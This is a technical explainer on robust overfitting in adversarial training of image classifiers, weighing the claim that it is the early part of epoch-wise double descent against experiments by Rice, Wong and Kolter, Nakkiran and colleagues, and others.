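# Robust overfitting and epoch-wise double descent in adversarial training

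## Adversarial training, test error and the question

In robust overfitting, a neural network's error on attacked test inputs starts to rise partway through adversarial training, while its error on attacked training inputs keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) reported this on four image datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They judged it separate from double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argued instead that the rise is the early part of a double descent, and that training runs of the usual length end before the second fall begins. Which account is right affects when to stop training. If error only rises, it makes sense to keep a copy of the network from before the rise, but a large enough second fall would justify a longer run.

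### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An image classifier turns pixel values into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this formally. If the classifier correctly assigns x to class c, then z is an adversarial example when its highest score belongs to another class and its distance from x is at most ε.

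The number ε is the perturbation radius. Most experiments in this debate measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) and set ε to 8/255. The attacker may therefore change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which a person may not notice.

Adversarial training tries to remove such examples by training on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over the network's weights of a maximum over perturbations. For a training set of inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the objective is

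$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where θ stands for the weights, f for the network, δᵢ for the perturbation of the i-th input and ℓ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that does the most damage. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even that damage is small. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as an average over the whole distribution of images, but a trainer has only a finite sample to sum over. Robust overfitting lives in the gap between the two, since the sum can approach zero while the average stays high.

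Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation inside the allowed range and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

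Each step determines whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moves the value by a fixed amount α in that direction, and cuts back any total change larger than the limit ε. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a pixel value that starts unchanged and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. PGD-10 takes ten steps, which allows some values to reverse direction as the others change.

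The trainer then updates the weights as in ordinary training, but uses the perturbed images with their original labels. For the next batch, PGD runs again against the updated network. The training inputs therefore change throughout the run, so adversarial training is less directly comparable to ordinary training than their similar curves suggest.

### Robust error and the strength of the attack

Standard error is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. Robust error is the share for which at least one perturbation within the radius leads to a misclassification. In practice, researchers estimate robust error by running a particular attack and counting its successes. The attack can miss adversarial examples, so the measured figure is a lower bound on the true robust error, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

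PGD can fail in this way, and Croce and Hein blame its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. As p approaches 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input shrinks towards zero, and a computer eventually rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any prediction. In one published defence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the gradient vanished at almost every pixel and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the estimate of robust error much more accurate. Very long training might conceivably cause the same problem, since minimising cross-entropy makes predictions ever more confident. A late fall in robust error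 therefore needs checking if it was measured only with PGD.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built for this purpose, is the usual one. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far, run on cross-entropy;
- the same method run on a loss that does not change when someone rescales the logits;
- FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class;
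- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's outputs and no gradients.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It is still commonly used, for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

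The choice of attack can change the shape of an error curve as well as its height. Dong and colleagues report results for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under both PGD with 1,000 steps and AutoAttack. Under PGD, robust test error rises 7.6 points, from 49.4% at the best checkpoint (the saved network with the lowest robust test error of the run) to 57.0% at the final one. Under AutoAttack, it rises 5.9 points, from 52.7% to 58.6%. Robust overfitting is clear under both attacks, but PGD makes the rise look larger because it misses more errors at the best checkpoint than at the final one. Discrepancies of this size matter when judging whether a curve later turns down by a few points.

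### Overfitting, variance and interpolation

Overfitting, in the ordinary sense, happens when a model fits accidental features of its training examples and does worse on new ones as a result. Statisticians usually explain it by splitting expected test error into parts. For a numerical prediction under squared error, the split at an input x is exact:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x)\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \sigma^2$$

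Here f is the true function, f̂ is the fitted one, σ² is the noise in the labels, and the averages are over possible training sets. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over those training sets, and it is high when a model is too simple for its task. Variance measures how much the fitted function changes from one training set to another. Researchers use the same terms for misclassification rates, although these do not decompose as neatly.

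According to textbooks, a more flexible model has less bias and more variance, so test error traces a U as flexibility increases. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended this curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example, including noisy ones. In one experiment, they fitted a simple model to 10,000 handwritten digits and varied its number of random features. Test error was highest at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability as a classifier. With more features, test error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U.

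Their explanation is that a model at the threshold has barely enough freedom to match the data, so its fit is contorted. A larger model can match the same data in many ways, and the fitting procedure picks a smooth one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this in terms of variance, which can grow very large near the threshold and then decline. On that reading, double descent is compatible with the split above and contradicts only the assumption that variance must keep growing with model size.

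Belkin and colleagues varied the size of the model and found model-wise double descent, where each point on the curve is a separate model. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) kept the network fixed and varied the number of epochs, or passes through the training set. Test error fell, rose and fell again as the number of epochs increased, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. To connect the two, they defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. A bigger network or a longer run raises this number, so either change should make test error rise to the same peak and then fall.

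The connection between robust overfitting and epoch-wise double descent is a hypothesis, and evidence for double descent over network width does not establish it over training epochs. Rice and colleagues found double descent over width in adversarial training, but robust error still rose late in training at every width they tried. This was their main reason for treating robust overfitting and double descent as separate phenomena.

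Interpolation is also harder in adversarial training. The network has to correctly classify whatever perturbed version of each image the current attack produces, so its robust training error has to approach zero. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only classify clean images. A network large enough to interpolate in ordinary training may therefore be far from interpolating in adversarial training.

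### The shapes a robust error curve can take

Ignoring small fluctuations, robust test error can follow three patterns as training proceeds. It can fall steadily, fall to a minimum and then rise, or fall, rise and fall again. Rice and colleagues described the second pattern as robust overfitting, and the third is epoch-wise double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues linked the same patterns in ordinary training to network size. Test error falls throughout for networks too small to interpolate the training data, falls and then rises for medium networks that barely reach zero training error, and falls, rises and falls again for sufficiently large ones. Dong and colleagues report the same ordering for adversarial training.

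A U-shaped test error curve and a double descent curve look the same until the second descent begins, so a run that stops while test error is rising is consistent with both. Even a much longer run without a second descent shows only that none occurred by its last epoch. Robust training error can partly help distinguish the two. If the analogy with ordinary training holds, test error should peak near the point where robust training error approaches zero. Test error that stays high long after that point is therefore much stronger evidence against a later second descent than test error that is high while the network still fits its training set poorly.

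### Three versions of the claim

Dong and colleagues argue that robust overfitting is "the early part of an epoch-wise double descent". This can be read as at least three claims of different strength, and evidence for the weakest does little to support the others.

The existence version holds that in at least one adversarial training setup, robust test error falls, rises and falls again. One example would establish it if the second descent exceeded the ordinary variation between epochs, recurred in repeated runs and also appeared under AutoAttack. If the descent appeared under PGD-10 but not under AutoAttack, the network would more likely have become harder for PGD to attack without becoming more robust. No single negative result could refute this version, but it would lose most of its appeal if large networks kept failing to show a second descent long after they had fitted their training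 sets.

The original-setting version concerns the conditions under which researchers first reported robust overfitting. In the leading example of Rice and colleagues, these were the CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 8/255, and a learning rate (the size of the weight updates) that drops sharply at epochs 100 and 150. Showing that the rise in robust test error there is the early part of a double descent requires the rest of the curve from the same conditions. The direct test is to extend the run without changing anything else. A second descent would support the claim, and a curve that stayed flat or kept rising well after robust training error had bottomed out would count heavily against it. The test is hard to run because, after two cuts in the learning rate, the weights may move so slowly that even a very long run changes them little. Holding the learning rate constant avoids this problem but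 changes the setting, so a second descent found that way is evidence only for the existence version.

The version with practical consequences is the claim that the second descent takes robust error below its first minimum, so that the final checkpoint beats the best one from before the rise. Double descent does not guarantee this. Belkin and colleagues write that error in their model-wise curves typically ends up below the earlier low point, while Nakkiran and colleagues say only that it may do so when training continues. In the example from Rice and colleagues, robust error reached 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 51.4%. If it then fell to 47%, that would be double descent, but the early checkpoint would still be better.

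To support longer training as advice, the final network would also have to beat the best early-stopped network that any standard schedule produces, under the same strong attack. Rice and colleagues found that smoother learning-rate schedules gave worse best checkpoints than sudden cuts did, so a long run at a constant rate could improve on its own first minimum and still lose to a short run with a better schedule. In that case, the claim that test error falls below its first minimum would hold for that run, but the case for early stopping would stand.

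## Epoch-wise double descent in ordinary training with noisy labels

The clearest examples of epoch-wise double descent come from ordinary training on images with deliberately corrupted labels. Nakkiran and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and with CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. With probability p, they replaced each training image's correct label with a random wrong one. They drew the wrong labels once, before training, so the same mistakes recurred in every epoch and a network could eventually memorise them.

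### Network size and the second descent

Their main network was ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier with shortcut connections between layers. They varied its width (the number of channels per layer) and trained each version for 4,000 epochs with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. With p at 20%, narrow, medium and wide networks produced the three curves already described, and only the wide ones showed a second descent. With p at 10%, test error could end below its first minimum, so stopping at the first rise would have missed the lower error.

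Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18 at 20% label noise with three optimisers and three kinds of learning-rate schedule, including one that cuts the rate whenever the training loss stops improving. They report double descent for all of them, with the timing of the peak depending on when the network fitted its training set. A second descent can therefore occur in ordinary training even when the learning rate falls. This may not carry over to adversarial training, where a cut at a fixed epoch can come long before the network has fitted its training set.

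*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that the interpolation threshold for one family of convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, was a base width of 15. Networks wider than this went through epoch-wise double descent. In narrower networks, test error had not come back down after 4,000 epochs, and training loss was not falling either.

### Effective model complexity

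Formally, the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T, for a data distribution D and a small tolerance τ, is

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\tau}(T) = \max\big\{\, n \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^n}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\big] \le \tau \,\big\}$$

Here S is a random sample of n labelled examples, and the error is the trained network's error on S. The training procedure includes the number of epochs, so training for longer raises the EMC.

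Nakkiran and colleagues compare the EMC with the number of examples in the training set, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. More training should lower test error while the EMC is well below that number, and again once it is well above. In between, more training may raise or lower test error, and this is where they expect a rise. A large network passes through all three regions during a long run. A network whose EMC levels off near 50,000 stays in the middle region, so its test error falls and then rises but doesn't fall again. If the EMC levels off much lower, test error never reaches the rise.

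They call the hypothesis informal. They had no principled way to choose τ and used 0.1, and they did not define how far above the training-set size is far enough. The hypothesis therefore does not predict when the second descent will begin.

There must also be a reason that error rises. For model size, Nakkiran and colleagues offer much the same intuition as Belkin and colleagues: wrong labels do the most damage to a network that can only just fit them. They expected something similar over training time.

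### Features learned at different speeds

In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) argue that epoch-wise double descent has a different cause from model-wise double descent, where the second descent comes from a late fall in variance. They measured variance over the training of a five-layer convolutional network that Nakkiran and colleagues had also used, and found that it only increased, so it could not explain the second descent. They proposed instead that a network learns different things at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and that two such curves with minima at different times can add up to a double descent.

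Linear regression shows how this works. Suppose that a label is a weighted sum of independent features plus noise, and that feature i has variance λᵢ and true weight wᵢ*. Suppose also that there are many more examples than features, so that each weight learns almost independently of the others. Because the labels are noisy, the weight that best fits the training set is wᵢ* + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ averages to zero over possible training sets. Gradient descent starts from a weight of zero, and each step closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap:

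$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; w_i + \eta\lambda_i\,(w_i^* + e_i - w_i)$$

Here η is the learning rate. After t steps, the gap has shrunk to (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ of its original size. For small steps this is close to exp(−rᵢt), where rᵢ = ηλᵢ is the rate at which the network learns the feature. The distance from the true weight is then

$$w_i(t) - w_i^* = -e^{-r_i t}\, w_i^* + \big(1-e^{-r_i t}\big)\, e_i$$

To get the feature's contribution to test error, square this, average over the noise and multiply by λᵢ. The cross term drops out because eᵢ averages to zero, which leaves

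$$E_i(t) = \underbrace{S_i\, e^{-2r_i t}}_{\text{signal not yet learned}} + \underbrace{N_i\,\big(1-e^{-r_i t}\big)^2}_{\text{noise already learned}}$$

with Sᵢ = λᵢ(wᵢ*)² for the signal and Nᵢ = λᵢ𝔼[eᵢ²] for the noise. The first term is squared bias and only shrinks. The second is variance and only grows. Their sum reaches its minimum when exp(−rᵢt) equals Nᵢ/(Sᵢ + Nᵢ), so a feature with a hundredth of the rate takes a hundred times as long to get there. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that the sum of these terms over all features, plus a constant for the noise in the test labels, closely approximates test error when examples greatly outnumber features. In their model Nᵢ is the same for every feature: the variance of the label noise divided by the number of examples.

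Take six fast features with a total signal of 1, noise of 0.05 each and a rate of 1, and one slow feature with a signal of 0.4, noise of 0.05 and a rate of 0.01. Leaving out the constant, the formula gives these errors:

| Time | Six fast features | Slow feature | Total | Total if the slow feature's rate is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
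| 5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

By time 1.5, the model has learned most of the signal in the fast features. After that it mainly fits their noise, which adds 0.07 to the error by time 5. At that point it has barely begun to learn the slow feature. The error from the slow feature then falls from 0.36 to 0.07, which more than offsets the earlier increase. The total error reaches a minimum of about 0.34 near time 220 and then rises slowly to 0.35.

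Changing the slow feature's rate from 0.01 to 1 removes the second descent, as the last column shows. All the features now learn together, and the total follows a single U-shaped curve with a minimum of 0.28, which is lower than the original run ever reached. Heckel and Yilmaz prove more generally, for their linear model, that choosing the step sizes so that all the minima coincide gives the lowest error early stopping can achieve. A second descent can therefore be a symptom of badly balanced learning rates, in which case rebalancing them would help more than training for longer.

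They tried this on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In the five-layer network, the final layer learned much faster than the convolutional layers before it. Using a smaller step size for that layer eliminated the double descent and lowered the best test error of the run. In ResNet18, smaller step sizes for the later half of the layers also removed the second descent. They have no theorem for either network, so the agreement with the linear model is qualitative. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) points to another possible cause that appears only when a linear model has a second layer, so the regression example probably doesn't fully explain double descent even in simple networks.

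### How much label noise

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, studied a related linear model in which noise affects only the fast features. They found two noise thresholds. Noise below the first is too weak to make the error rise. Above the second, the error still falls twice, but its first minimum is lower than its second.

The seven-feature example has both thresholds. If the noise per feature is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the error from the fast features grows too little to raise the total error, which falls until it levels off near 0.14. If the noise is 0.15 per feature, total error falls to 0.87, climbs to 1.25, and then falls only to 1.01, so early stopping still gives a lower error despite the large second descent.

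Stephenson and Lee then trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at several widths, with 0 to 10% of labels wrong and ten random seeds for each combination. With clean labels, test error fell steadily at every width. At widths of 64 (the standard) and 92, a small peak appeared at 2.5% noise, about as large as the normal variation between epochs, and became clear at higher noise levels. Widths of 4 and 32 showed little or no double descent at any noise level.

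The end of training gave the lowest error for noise between 2.5% and 5% at width 64, and between 2.5% and 7.5% at width 92. At 10% noise, the first minimum was lower at both widths. Nakkiran and colleagues had found a case at 10% in which the end of training gave the lower error, but they used Adam, whereas Stephenson and Lee used plain stochastic gradient descent. The upper threshold seems to depend on the training set-up as well as on the data. The wider network tolerated more noise before early stopping became the better choice, although two widths are weak evidence for a trend.

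Two further experiments tested the idea of slow but useful features. In one, Stephenson and Lee removed the smaller principal components from the training images. These are the directions in which the images vary least, and they mostly carry fine detail. When only the 100 largest components remained, holding 90% of the variance, double descent vanished and test error rose. This fits the idea, but they didn't alter the test images, so some of the increase in error may come from the mismatch between training and test images.

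The other experiment is harder to explain away. At each stage of training, it replaced the final layer's weights with an approximate formula for the values they would reach after infinitely long training. Double descent disappeared at every noise level from 0 to 40%. Test error was the same as with standard training when the labels were clean, and lower when they were noisy.

They regard this as a counterexample to the EMC hypothesis, since the procedure goes past the point of fitting the whole training set without a peak in test error. That may be too strong, because Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that test error in the middle region "might decrease or increase", so a missing peak does not contradict them. The result does show that fitting the whole training set is not enough to cause a rise, and EMC cannot predict when one will happen. The dispute remains unresolved, and *New Multiple Descent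 Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports both explanations and describes the epoch-wise form as less explored than the model-wise one.

### What changes inside the network

The experiments with step sizes and with the replaced final layer both suggest that the last layer gets ahead of the rest of the network. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divide a network at the same point, into an encoder that turns an input into features and a readout, the final linear layer, that turns features into class scores. They attribute one example of epoch-wise double descent to the encoder's features getting worse for a time and the readout being poorly matched to them, and they attribute both problems to a non-standard training recipe. On this account, the encoder lags behind the final layer, and some of what it has learned also deteriorates.

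None of this identifies the slow features in real images. Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) examined two candidates, shape and texture, in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*. They took a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained it for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. During training, they estimated what share of the neurons in its last convolutional layer encoded shape and what share encoded texture by comparing each neuron's responses to pairs of images with the same shape or the same texture.

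The shape share rose and fell with test error during the first descent (a correlation of 0.90) and the rise that followed (0.77), but not from epoch 41, when the second descent began (−0.03). The second descent is the part of the curve that is most important for the slow-feature account to explain. The correlation was also unstable, turning negative over the first descent and the rise when 60% of the labels were wrong.

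Iwase and colleagues also ran the experiment without label noise. The shape and texture shares still swung back and forth, but test error showed no double descent. The researchers suggest that training may have phases that do not show up in test error. If so, a change in which features a network relies on is not enough to raise its test error. They also doubt that shape and texture directly cause double descent.

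In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) studied how a network's test performance can recover while it continues to fit wrong labels. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, running a seven-layer network for 100,000 epochs and five- and three-layer networks for a million. Only the seven-layer network showed a second descent, judged by test loss. It fitted the correctly labelled images in the first 100 epochs. Its test loss rose over the next several thousand epochs as it fitted the mislabelled images, then fell from about epoch 7,000.

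During the rise, the network began to process correctly labelled and mislabelled training images differently. For example, its average internal response to frogs labelled as frogs diverged from its response to frogs with another label, most strongly in the layers near the output. Test images it classified correctly produced responses like those to correctly labelled training images, and test images it misclassified produced responses like those to mislabelled ones. Kubo and colleagues infer that a small part of the network learns the general pattern while the rest memorises the wrong labels, which limits how much those labels harm its classification of new images.

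Separation alone cannot cause the second descent, because the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well and fitted the labels equally closely but had no second descent. Kubo and colleagues also attribute a role to a single neuron in an early layer, whose activation became far larger than its neighbours' around the time the second descent began. Similar neurons emerged in the smaller networks just before their million epochs of training ended, so those runs may have been too short to show a second descent.

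Their results only partly match the earlier size pattern. Test loss rose in the three-layer network but not in the five-layer one, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues had found a rise in medium networks and a steady fall in small ones. The timing also varies widely between set-ups. The second descent began at epoch 41 in the pretrained ResNet18 and at about epoch 7,000 here, with a learning rate ten times lower and a very different network.

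### Whether label noise is necessary

Label noise is not sufficient for epoch-wise double descent. Narrow versions of ResNet18 showed almost no double descent when 10% of the labels were wrong. With 20% wrong, Heckel and Yilmaz eliminated it in wider networks by changing the step sizes of some layers.

Label noise is not always necessary for epoch-wise double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a two-layer network on noiseless labels generated by a linear rule, and test error still fell, rose and fell again. The regression formula cannot produce this, because without noise each feature's error only shrinks. Their bound on the two-layer network's error also has a growing term, but that term depends on the labels and remains when the noise is zero. Reducing the second layer's step size removed the double descent here too.

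Evidence from real applications is weaker. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) trained networks to sort particle collisions into four types. Test loss showed epoch-wise double descent when the types appeared in their natural, very unequal proportions, but not when they were balanced. The paper proposes that imbalance changes how fast a network learns individual features. However, the unbalanced set had 7 million events and the balanced one had 800,000, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imbalance.

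The evidence is more consistent for CIFAR, where ordinary training has needed some wrong labels to produce a second descent. Nakkiran and colleagues list no epoch-wise double descent in any clean-label setting where they looked for it, including some CIFAR-100 and translation settings where test error did peak as model size increased. Stephenson and Lee saw none on CIFAR-10 with less than 2.5% label noise.

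Nakkiran and colleagues think that wrong labels are a proxy for a broader problem they call model mis-specification, a mismatch between the true pattern in the data and the patterns the network can easily represent. They give the example of wrong labels that follow a fixed rule too complicated for the network to discover. Because the rule is deterministic, a perfect classifier would make no more errors than with correct labels, but the network's error curve would look the same as with random noise.

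One of their results suggests that adversarial training creates such a difficulty by itself. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, ordinary training of ResNet18 gave only a plateau in test error near the interpolation threshold. Adversarial training on half of the same images gave a prominent peak in robust test error as network width varied. They report no epoch-wise result for adversarial training.

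Rice and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 with its original labels. In ordinary training on those labels, error doesn't rise, so there can be no second descent. Dong and colleagues argue that the adversarial perturbation itself acts as label noise, but even if they are right, that explains only why robust error rises. In the seven-feature example, setting the slow feature's signal to zero while leaving the noise unchanged makes total error fall to 0.23, climb to 0.30 by time 5 and end at 0.35. Robust error can fall again only if the network still has something useful to learn after the rise begins, and enough capacity and training time to learn it.

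## Robust overfitting in the 2020 experiments of Rice, Wong and Kolter

Rice and colleagues trained most of their networks for 200 epochs, a twentieth of the 4,000 that Nakkiran and colleagues used in ordinary training. One likely reason is that adversarial training is slow, because PGD-10 needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for every weight update. The logs in Rice and colleagues' code repository, *robust overfitting*, include a CIFAR-10 run of 110 epochs that took ten hours with one of their smaller networks. At that speed, 4,000 epochs would have taken about 15 days.

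### The standard experiment

For CIFAR-10, Rice, Wong and Kolter used stochastic gradient descent on batches of 128 images, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They set weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, to 0.0005. They generated adversarial examples for training using PGD-10 with a radius of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, and used the same attack to measure robust error on the test images.

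Rice, Wong and Kolter ran most experiments on a pre-activation ResNet-18, which applies normalisation and the nonlinearity before each convolution instead of after. For the main CIFAR-10 result they used a much larger Wide ResNet with width factor 10. The Wide ResNet's best robust error was 43.2%, against 46.7% for the ResNet-18, so figures from the two networks are not interchangeable.

They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on ImageNet. These are the results for ℓ∞ attacks, with standard error at the same checkpoints:

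| Dataset | Radius | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Standard error, best | Standard error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The final figures are averages over the last five epochs, and comparing an average with the lowest error of the run slightly exaggerates the gap. On CIFAR-10, though, final robust error had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points over those epochs, far too small to account for a gap of 8.2 points. Standard error, which is measured on clean test images, fell slightly, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

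The ImageNet result is less clear. Rice and colleagues started with a published robust network that had a robust error of 66.4% and continued training it at a learning rate of 0.001. Its robust error fell to 62.7% and then rose. Over the last five epochs, the standard deviation was 8.9 points for robust error and 14.3 points for standard error. Training this erratic may involve instability as well as overfitting, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

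Robust overfitting also appeared with other attacks and training methods. When Rice and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.4% to 31.1%. With TRADES, a training method that balances standard error against robust error, robust error rose from 45.0% to 50.6% under the ℓ∞ attack. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation radii, though the effect is much weaker at 2/255 than at 8/255.

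Robust overfitting shows up only on test images, and under the same attack as in training. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a weak one-step attack loses its robustness to PGD, even on its training images.

### The first cut in the learning rate

The repository's logs show, epoch by epoch, how robust error on CIFAR-10 fell and rose around a cut in the learning rate. This run used a ResNet-18 and a single cut, from 0.1 to 0.01, at epoch 60:

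| Epoch | Robust training error | Robust test error | Standard test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 (last before the cut) | 54.0% | 52.8% | 26.6% |
| 60 | 47.7% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| 64 (best checkpoint) | 43.7% | 47.4% | 18.9% |
| 84 | 39.3% | 49.3% | 17.9% |
| 109 (end) | 36.1% | 51.9% | 16.7% |

Before the learning rate cut, the network did about as well on attacked test images as on attacked training images, and both errors had almost stopped improving. A single epoch at the lower rate then reduced robust test error by more than four percentage points. The gap between training and test error appeared only afterwards.

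Robust test error was unusually high in the last epoch compared with the epochs just before it. It averaged 50.8% over the final five epochs and 53.8% over the ten epochs before the learning-rate cut, so robust overfitting reversed about half of the improvement that followed the cut. The final network was still slightly more robust than the network before the cut. The size of a rise measured from the best checkpoint therefore depends partly on how low the error fell after the cut.

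*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) proposes a reason for this sequence. At a high learning rate, the weights keep moving around a region of low loss. Cutting the rate quickly narrows that movement, which lowers test error. Further training at the low rate moves the weights to places where the loss has higher curvature, so the same small movements raise test error more.

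Robust overfitting can occur without a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust test error began to rise before the first cut. Under the ℓ2 attack, the rise began after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. The ImageNet run is consistent with this, since robust error rose while the learning rate was constant at 0.001.

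They also tested whether the suddenness of the cut was to blame, by training the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four smoother schedules:

- **Multiple decay** started at 0.1 and subtracted 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs in total.
- **Linear decay** kept the rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, lowered it steadily to 0.01 over the next 50, and held it there for 50 more.
- **Cosine decay** lowered the rate from 0.1 to zero along a cosine curve over 200 epochs.
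- **The cyclic schedule** raised the rate from zero to 0.2 over the first 80 epochs and lowered it back to zero by epoch 200.

These schedules produced smoother error curves but did not prevent robust overfitting. The cyclic schedule came closest to preventing it, with its best checkpoint near the end of the run, but stretching the schedule to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) repeated the test with cosine and linear schedules over 200 epochs and found severe robust overfitting after epoch 130. It attributes this to the small learning rate that any such schedule eventually reaches, which agrees with the threshold that Rice and colleagues suggested.

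Adjusting the original schedule helped very little, and robust overfitting occurred in every case. Moving the first learning-rate cut from epoch 100 to between epochs 60 and 90 raised the best robust error from 46.7% to between 46.9% and 47.4%. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 gave a best robust error of 46.0%.

### Early stopping and the alternatives

Early stopping requires choosing a checkpoint. Choosing it by its error on the test images would compromise the evaluation, because the test set would no longer be independent of the choice. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

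With a sample of only 1,000 images and an error near 47%, the measurement has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The method still works because several checkpoints after the learning rate cut are almost equally good, and the later ones are worse by more than this standard error.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of published methods. The 43.4% robust error reported for TRADES came from a checkpoint soon after the first learning-rate cut. With the same architecture and attack, ordinary adversarial training reached 42.3% when Rice and colleagues stopped it early. Much of the apparent progress over ordinary adversarial training had therefore come from when researchers stopped training. Croce and Hein then tested the released early-stopped networks with AutoAttack. According to the repository, the networks ranked first in April 2020 among CIFAR-10 defences that used no extra data, so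 their robustness was not just an artefact of PGD.

Rice and colleagues then asked whether regularisation, meaning any change that discourages a network from fitting accidental details, could make early stopping unnecessary. They tuned each method separately on the ResNet-18:

| Method | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
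| Cutout (blanking out a square of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of these final errors is lower than the 46.9% from early stopping. The appendix gives 51.4% for the ℓ2 penalty instead of 55.2%, but that is also higher. With either penalty, a weak setting leaves robust overfitting in place, while a strong one closes the gap between training and test error mainly by making the network fit its training set badly, so robust test error is still high.

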